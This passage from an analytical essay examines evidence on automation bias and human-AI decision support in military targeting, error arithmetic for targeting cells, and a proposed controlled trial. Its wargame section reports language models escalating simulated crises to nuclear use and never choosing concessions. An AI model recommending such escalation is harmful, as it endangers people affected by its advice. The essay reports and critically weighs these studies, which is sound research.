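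This estimate is fragile. The test had time limits that the practice did not, and a slight imbalance in the random assignment would change the figure of 29 considerably. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm. Their experiment gives a usable rate of automation bias but not a reliable rate of algorithm aversion.

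### Explaining the cadets' advantage

Cadets were better at the task, so they had less reason to defer to advice from any source. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by taking advice, so taking it is not obviously a bias. A gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but those scores are a coarse measure of skill because they are based on only five pictures.

The researchers partly credit training, but acknowledge they cannot prove this. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, and 33 of the 236 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, compared with 25 of the 9,000 people in the nine-country survey. But in the regression, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This makes AI knowledge a less likely explanation, though military training in general could still have helped.

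The two groups also differed in other ways. All the cadets had chosen a military career and won a place at a selective academy, and 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. The surveys were three years apart, and chatbots came into wide use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft by its wings does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but less clearly true of the decision to trust an algorithm. Testing the same cadets before and after a course on AI would better isolate the effect of training.

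Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when told its testing was unfinished. Civilians' rates barely differed between the two conditions, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible in general, but here it could not improve accuracy because the well-tested advisers were wrong just as often as the others. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, about twice the rates in its text, and the paper does not explain the difference. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

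Participants switched about as often with human advice as with AI advice. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice; for civilians the rates were 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Much of what the paper calls automation bias may therefore be a willingness to take advice from any source, and a human analyst who was wrong as often as the algorithm might have misled nearly as many people.

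The cadets expressed more scepticism about AI than the civilians did. The share of cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than people was about 7 percentage points larger than the share who agreed, while among civilians the share who agreed was nearly 27 points larger. A study published by the Modern War Institute found that serving US personnel also question the value of working with AI-enhanced weapons in a major war. Opinions like these are weak evidence of behaviour, since an officer can distrust AI in general and still accept a particular recommendation.

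### Strike approvals in Israel

Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler studied a decision closer to those made in Gaza. Their *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online by the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They reconstructed the interface and functions of a real targeting system, according to the abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions.

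*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers varied the source of the information behind a proposed strike. Participants were more willing to approve the strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

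He and the abstract give the direction of these effects but not their size. A gap of two percentage points can be statistically significant with 2,015 participants but would matter much less to a command chain than a gap of 20.

The researchers also tested "explainable AI", features that show users what a recommendation is based on. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, wrote that the first experiment's scenarios lacked this information and that the second added three pieces of source data to each. According to the abstract, the explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups.

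The gap could have closed because participants approved more AI-based strikes after seeing the evidence, or because they approved fewer strikes based on human intelligence when the details exposed weaknesses that an officer's authority had hidden. An army that wants its staff to use a new system would welcome the first result, while the second would suggest that they had trusted their colleagues too much. If the researchers compared one experiment with the other, differences in the scenarios or participants could also explain some of the change.

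### When refusing a strike is an error

The West Point researchers knew whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile, so they could tell which decisions were correct. The main result in Israel is a difference in approvals, which does not show which decisions were correct. Suppose participants see 100 proposed strikes, 80 on genuine military targets and 20 on civilians whom the intelligence has misidentified. They approve 85 when the information comes from an officer and 70 when it comes from software. If the 15 extra refusals are all for strikes on civilians, distrust of the software has prevented 15 wrongful attacks. If they are all for strikes on genuine targets, it has prevented none and let 15 targets go.

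A lower approval rate therefore shows only that people treated the two sources differently. It does not establish algorithm aversion, because following the software might not have given a better result. The difference could equally mean that people trusted human officers too much, as the gunship crew over Kunduz trusted a relayed description over correct coordinates.

The result for high collateral damage is especially hard to call a mistake. A wrongly approved strike kills more people when many civilians are nearby, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before approving one. An approving officer can also ask a human colleague how reliable a source is, but may be unable to ask the software. The gap disappeared once explanations showed participants more of the evidence, which suggests they may have been reluctant to approve a strike they could not check, whatever they thought of algorithms.

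A finding of no automation bias also needs careful interpretation, because comparing responses to human and machine advice can show whether participants defer more to the machine, but not whether they defer too much to both. If participants had approved 95 per cent of human recommendations and 90 per cent of the software's, the comparison would show aversion to the software, even though they accepted nearly everything. To detect overreliance, researchers need to include recommendations they know are wrong and count how many participants approve them.

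### Advice and total error

Both experiments compare machine advice with human advice because that isolates the effect of the source. The West Point researchers made human and machine advice wrong equally often, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the label. This is good experimental design, but it removes the main reason for buying a decision support system, which is that its advice might be better. The number of wrong approvals depends on two things:

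wrong approvals = wrong recommendations × share of them that people approve

If officers approve 90 per cent of an analyst's wrong recommendations and 95 per cent of a machine's, they defer more to the machine. But they will still approve fewer wrong strikes with the machine than with the analyst if the machine is wrong half as often.

The civilians' results in the aircraft experiment show how much the quality of the advice matters. On the rough split used above, AI advice led them to correct a wrong answer in about 78 trials and abandon a right one in 143, so it made them less accurate overall. If the AI had been right nine times in ten and they had responded in the same way, its advice would have led to about 88 corrections and 18 new errors in 1,000 trials. They would then have become more accurate with the same rate of automation bias.

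A command chain also has sources of error that neither experiment covers. A survey of individuals holds constant the choice of which objects to examine, the checks others make before and after the approving officer sees a recommendation, and the number of recommendations.

Shereshevsky thinks the number of targets is a greater risk than deference, though he bases that view on theory, not on the experiments. He compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 80 per cent of the first group but, being more sceptical of the system, only 50 per cent of the second, they would still authorise about 9,000 strikes a year with the system, compared with 80 without it.

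Shereshevsky is mainly concerned with lawful attacks. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require an army to attack every lawful target, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike them all. Software partly removes that limit. Civilian deaths can then rise without any increase in misidentification, and the rise would not show up in even a perfect measure of automation bias. He leaves open whether armies deeply hostile to an enemy would cause much less destruction without these systems.

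### Conditions in a real command chain

Participants at West Point had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas staff who use the Maven Smart System start from a label the software has already drawn on the image. Forming a view first probably protects people from automation bias, because it gives them something to compare the advice with, but it may also make them reluctant to change their minds. An experiment that showed half the participants the machine's answer first would measure how much the order matters. If it matters a lot, changing the display could prevent errors more cheaply than retraining the staff.

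Ten pictures are also too few to create a habit. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The West Point advice was wrong about half the time, and the cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the whole survey. Their 8 per cent may therefore understate the rate among officers who have used a reliable system for months.

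In combat, officers might rely on machine advice more or less than the cadets did. The cadets had seconds to decide, but no one's life depended on their answers. Under real stress, a tired officer might accept a recommendation to save effort, or cling to a first impression as the crew of the Vincennes did. Anger may also affect decisions, since the reader who summarised *Black Box Warfare* under Schneier's post reported that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Another reader wondered whether personnel had been more cautious than usual because they knew researchers were watching.

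Simulations can reproduce some of this pressure. The Australian Army Research Centre published a study by Dobos and colleagues that put officer cadets in realistic scenarios instead of relying on surveys alone. The cadets seemed indifferent to the imitation AI labels, which fits neither "bias" nor "aversion".

Orders can override individual judgement, but participants in both experiments decided alone, and no superior told them how to treat the software or how many targets to approve. That may be why the findings look so different from one officer's account of approvals in Gaza that took about 20 seconds. RUSI says such hurried checks probably result from a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Kahn and colleagues argue that an army makes an organisational error if its procedures require people to trust an algorithm too much, and they suggest testing this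 with teams.

The aircraft experiment measures only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, as Patriot operators did in 2003. It cannot detect errors of omission, such as taking the lack of a warning as reassurance, which some staff reportedly did before the Minab strike. Participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer. To measure omissions, researchers could ask two groups to search the same images for protected buildings and give one group software that marks most of them. They could then compare how often each group finds the buildings the software missed.

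## How the choice of comparison changes the verdict

The West Point and Israeli experiments compared advice from a machine with advice from a person. Civilian researchers more often compare people who have software with people who don't, and with the software working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

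### Two verdicts from the same experiments

The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy or quality, so the researchers converted every result into an effect size. They used Hedges' g, which is roughly:

effect size = (average score of the team − average score of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Across 370 effect sizes, people with AI scored on average 0.64 standard deviations above people alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (0.07 to 0.39 below). The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. On a test where it is 10 points, people with AI would score 6.4 points higher than people alone and 2.3 points lower than the better of people or AI alone.

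One of the experiments asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were wrong 45 per cent of the time, the software 27 per cent, and people using the software 31 per cent. Using the software therefore reduced error compared with people working alone, but produced more error than the software alone. The same researchers ran a bird-identification task with software that was also wrong 27 per cent of the time. There people alone were wrong 19 per cent of the time, and people using the software 10 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the software. Across all the experiments, people using software did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the software, and worse than the software alone when the software was more accurate.

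If law or policy requires a person to approve every attack, the software alone is not an option, and the comparison with unaided people is the relevant one in practice. The comparison with the better performer is useful for deciding whether the human check improves accuracy. That comparison is slightly harsh, because picking the higher score afterwards rewards luck, as it did in DASH-3's 97 per cent against 48. The figure of 0.64 may be too generous, since the researchers found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published.

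*AutoAnalysis*, a newer analysis by the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), reached similar results. AI agents found and read 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier study. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone, based on 1,955 effect sizes, and 0.35 below whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. The second comparison uses only the 171 effect sizes that came with a score for the AI alone, a small and possibly unusual subset. The researchers themselves audited just 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded simple classifiers and rule-based aids, so their results are more relevant to software that drafts plans than to older kinds of decision aid.

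*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that people and AI combine better when participants receive explanations and learn how their decisions turned out. Command chains often lack feedback on outcomes. For example, the Israeli military rarely tried to count civilian deaths after its strikes in Gaza, according to its own officers.

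### One targeting cell, four comparisons

Experiments like these measure performance on tasks that researchers assign. They don't measure whether the software changes how many decisions an organisation makes, which can matter more than accuracy.

A hypothetical targeting cell makes 50 decisions a week and gets 10 per cent wrong. With a new decision aid, it makes 400 a week and gets 7 per cent wrong. With an older tool, it would make 100 a week and also get 7 per cent wrong. If the cell instead took twice as long over each case, it would make 25 a week and get 5 per cent wrong. For now, all errors count equally.

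| Arrangement | Decisions a week | Error rate | Wrong decisions | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without the aid | 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 |
| People with the older tool | 100 | 7% | 7 | 93 |
| People given more time | 25 | 5% | 1.25 | 23.75 |
| People with the new aid | 400 | 7% | 28 | 372 |

The new aid is an improvement on the unaided cell if the measure is the error rate, which falls by 30 per cent, but much worse if the measure is the number of wrong decisions, which rises from 5 to 28. The error rate would have to fall to 1.25 per cent for 400 decisions to contain only five errors.

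Compared with the older tool, the new aid does not even improve accuracy. If the army already owns the older tool, the new aid adds only speed, and a vendor who compares it only with unaided people is taking credit for an improvement the army could have had anyway. People given more time have a lower error rate and fewer total errors than the new aid, though they make fewer decisions.

Errors rise from 5 to 28 because the cell makes more decisions, even though a smaller share of them are wrong. At the old pace of 50 decisions, the cell would have made 3.5 errors with the aid, 1.5 fewer than before. The 350 additional decisions add 24.5. A commander who wanted no more than five errors a week could use the aid for up to 71 decisions, 21 more than the cell managed without it.

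If people without the aid had to make all 400 decisions and still got 10 per cent wrong, they would make 40 errors, so the aid would prevent 12 a week. Compared with the original 50 decisions, the aid adds 23 errors a week. Both statements are true, and the choice between them depends on what would have happened to the other 350 cases without the aid.

In air defence, the number of decisions a crew faces depends heavily on the enemy. If 400 aircraft approach and the crew has time to assess only 50, the other 350 keep coming. If 20 of the 400 are hostile and the crew picks which to assess at random, it will miss 17 or 18 attackers on average. A real crew would do better by starting with the most threatening aircraft, but any attackers it missed should still count as errors. In deliberate targeting, by contrast, a building that nobody examines usually stays standing. The army may lose a chance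 to hit a real target, but it does not kill people in a building chosen by mistake.

### One fault, many errors

The average of 28 errors a week doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If each decision independently has a 7 per cent chance of being wrong, about 19 weeks in 20 will have between 18 and 38 errors. But suppose the aid causes 12 errors every week and, in one week out of ten, a fault makes another 160 decisions wrong, perhaps because someone loaded an outdated map or the enemy changed its camouflage. The average is still 28, but the error rate is 3 per cent in most weeks and 43 per cent in weeks with the fault. A four-week test would have about a two-in-three chance of missing the fault.

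Errors are correlated when one makes others more likely. People's mistakes can be less correlated than a program's, because a tired analyst may misread one image while a colleague reads the next one correctly. A single faulty program repeats its error in every case that triggers the fault. In a bad week, the cell's reviewers would face 172 wrong decisions. If the fault affected one type of building, the cell might approve attacks on many buildings of that type.

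But people in a command chain can also make the same error. Several sailors on the Vincennes remembered a descent that never happened, and successive reviewers of the Minab site left the same wrong label in place. A shared database or a colleague's confident report can spread a mistake through a human-only chain too. Once found, a shared fault is also easier to repair than the separate mistakes of hundreds of analysts.

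Language models may repeat their errors less consistently than other software. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 9,514 questions about nuclear policy, five times each. On questions about escalating a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who got a wrong recommendation from such a model might get a different one by asking again, but would have no obvious way of knowing which to believe.

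Seven of the eight models nevertheless chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That may reflect differences in real nuclear policy, so it is not necessarily an error, but it shows that models from different companies can lean the same way. Using a second model to check the first may therefore offer less protection than it seems to. Vaccaro and colleagues, who used a second model family to audit their AI agents, likewise warn that different families may make similar errors.

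### Crisis simulations without human players

Without a baseline, software can seem more dangerous than it is, as well as more useful. In several studies, language models leading imaginary countries in war games escalated crises, sometimes with nuclear weapons. Unless people play the same games, we can't tell whether the models are more aggressive than human leaders or the games encourage aggression.

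In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran early wargame simulations with language models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2 per cent of its actions in a scenario that began peacefully. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training did so in about 7 per cent. Rivera and colleagues say that people tend to be more cautious in similar wargames, but they base that comparison on other games.

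In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the 21 games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported both results. TechSpot relayed a researcher's warning that AI agents could amplify one another's responses, in contrast to "more measured human decision-making". Payne's study had no human players, so it did not test whether people would have been more measured.

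Payne compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. He acknowledges that this record contains few great-power crises, all of which ended without nuclear use. Kennedy and Khrushchev had reason to fear for their lives and countries in 1962. Someone playing a leader in a game has less to fear, so a human player would be a closer comparison to the models than a real president.

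The rules of Payne's game also pushed towards escalation. To represent accidents or misunderstood orders, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, but never with a milder one. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games and turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately started the only other all-out war. Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. People playing under the same rules might also have become more aggressive as time ran out.

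Payne's 95 per cent is partly so much higher than the result from Jensen and colleagues because it counts games, while theirs counts individual responses. Their models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of responses about escalation, but an average game in Payne's study contained about 31 choices. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include at least one instance. At 9 per cent per choice, about 95 per cent of games would. This conversion is only rough because choices within a game affect one another, but the two results are closer than the headline figures make them look. Jensen and colleagues state that they have no human baseline and recommend collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios.

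A third game made a nuclear launch unusually attractive. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one country has nuclear weapons, and it wins immediately if it uses them. The experiment varied only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than when they reasoned in English. This inconsistency is a good reason not to rely on those models, however people would play the same game. But a high launch rate in a game that rewards launching is weak evidence that a model is more warlike than a person.

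### Experts and models in the same crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, supplied the missing comparison between human teams and models. They recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three models played the same scenario separately. Each team advised the US president in two rounds, with 21 possible actions in all. Between the rounds, an American AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

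GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first round, all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often than the experts to let the AI weapon find targets automatically. The models' choices barely changed when the researchers described the players as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, so the models were poor at representing different kinds of people.

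Some of the models' aggression looks less remarkable when compared with the experts' results. After an aggressive first round, GPT-4 chose aggressive actions in the second 99 per cent of the time, while the human teams did so 94 per cent of the time. The gap was larger after a more conciliatory first round, when 65 per cent of human teams turned aggressive, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the difference between them and GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

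Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models "can be more aggressive" than people and advise against substituting them for human recommendations. Payne summarises the study more strongly, saying the models were significantly more aggressive. The researchers also told the models to imitate a team of human players rather than give their own best advice. The scenario had no correct answer, so a model that disagreed with the experts was not necessarily wrong, and the experts themselves could have been too aggressive.

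### Arguments over the fair baseline

Proponents of decision support can fairly object when critics compare it with perfection. People in every command chain make mistakes, and rejecting a better tool because it sometimes fails means accepting a larger number of human errors. At 50 decisions a week, the hypothetical aid would prevent 78 errors a year. The people those errors would have killed are as real as the people killed by the aid's mistakes, although nobody can identify them in advance.

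Supporters can also argue that commanders, not software, set the tempo. An army that wants fewer errors can cap the number of decisions and keep the gain in accuracy. On this view, the blame for the 28 errors belongs to the order that set the tempo rather than to the software. The additional decisions may also have military value.

Critics reply that armies buy these systems largely because they are fast. Maven's 20-person cell and Israel's faster target production were both promoted for their output. They argue that a predictable result of introducing a tool is part of its effect, even if another commander could have avoided it. A cap works only if someone imposes it, and officers in Gaza described pressure to propose more targets.

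The number of errors is also the measure that matters most to people who live near possible targets. If a town has 10,000 civilian buildings and every wrong decision leads to an attack on one of them at random, 5 errors a week would give each building a weekly risk of 1 in 2,000. With 28 errors, the risk would rise to about 1 in 360, even though the army now makes a smaller proportion of its decisions badly.

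Critics have the better argument when an army is deciding whether to introduce a system and nothing limits its use. Anyone who counts the aid's 327 extra right decisions as a benefit must also count its 23 extra wrong ones as a harm. The error rate is the better measure when an army is choosing between two tools for the same fixed workload, or when the enemy determines the workload, as in air defence. Where a commander can wait, the comparison should also include people given more time.

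The software did not necessarily cause every increase in tempo. Looser rules alone could explain the rise in American strikes in Somalia, and the false record of the Minab school was older than Maven. Researchers have to measure how much of an increase in tempo a tool caused before they can count it as part of the tool's effect.

### A trial that could separate the effects

An experiment could measure that. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a useful precedent, a set of crisis games in early 2023 that the think tank designed as a randomised controlled trial. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. A trial of decision support would randomly assign whole teams of analysts, lawyers and commanders to the following conditions.

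| Condition | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Existing process and tools at the usual pace | How many errors people make now |
| Existing process with twice the time for each case | Whether patience does as well as software |
| New platform with its recommendations switched off | How much better maps and search help by themselves |
| New platform with recommendations and a fixed number of cases | Whether the advice lowers the error rate at an equal workload |
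| New platform with recommendations, at a pace the team chooses | How far tempo rises, and what happens to the error count |
| Software alone | Whether people remove the software's errors or add their own |

Each team could work under several conditions in random order, with different but similar cases in each, so that practice did not favour the newest tool. Among the teams that choose their own pace, the organisers could tell half that accuracy matters most and give the other half a daily target. If only the teams with a target made many more errors, the target would be a larger part of the problem than the software.

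The cases need known answers, so organisers could take them from old files on sites that investigators later visited, or stage them on a training range. Most objects should be harmless, as they are in war. Participants should have weeks of practice with the tool, which the West Point cadets lacked. They should then work full shifts, some at night, with interruptions, outdated records and failing data links.

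The main outcomes would be wrong approvals, wrong refusals and missed threats, each counted per decision and per week. Researchers should record requests for more surveillance separately, since waiting is sometimes the right decision. Timing should include preparing the data and checking the output. Researchers should also report how many of the software's wrong recommendations people approved, and whether errors occurred singly or in groups.

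Separating errors by kind can reverse the verdict again. Suppose that three of the unaided cell's five errors are attacks on civilian buildings, while only one of the 28 errors made with the aid is such an attack and the other 27 are refusals of real targets. The aid then causes far more errors but fewer civilian deaths. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combined measures that weight errors by the harm they do. They add that a human check may be worth having even where AI is more accurate on average, if people catch the rare and very harmful mistakes. Any weighting is a moral judgement, so researchers should also publish the count for each kind of error.

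Rare errors are hard to measure by waiting for them. If a team makes 400 independent decisions in a week without a severe mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent, or three a week. Organisers could instead plant difficult cases, such as a school that a database lists as a barracks. If teams catch 48 of 60 planted cases, they miss one in five. If an audit then finds the same fault in 1 per cent of real files, a team that makes 400 decisions a week would miss about 40 such cases a year. Organisers should spread the planted cases thinly across teams, because participants who see several in one shift will start looking for them.

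The trial would have to be large. Reliably distinguishing a 10 per cent error rate from a 7 per cent one takes about 1,350 decisions in each condition, or 27 teams making 50 decisions each, if every decision is independent. But teammates share information and habits, and even a correlation of 0.05 between their decisions would raise the requirement to about 93 teams, nearly twice as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited. Testing each team under several conditions would reduce that number. If the tool uses a language model, the organisers should also run each case through it several times, since a single answer may not be typical.

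Neither the developer nor the command that wants to buy the system should score the results. At least two outside assessors should judge each decision without knowing which condition produced it. The organisers should publish how often the assessors disagreed and the results for every product tested, then test the winner again on new cases. The assessors should settle the correct answers before the first team starts, because afterwards they may be tempted to treat whatever an experienced officer approved as correct.
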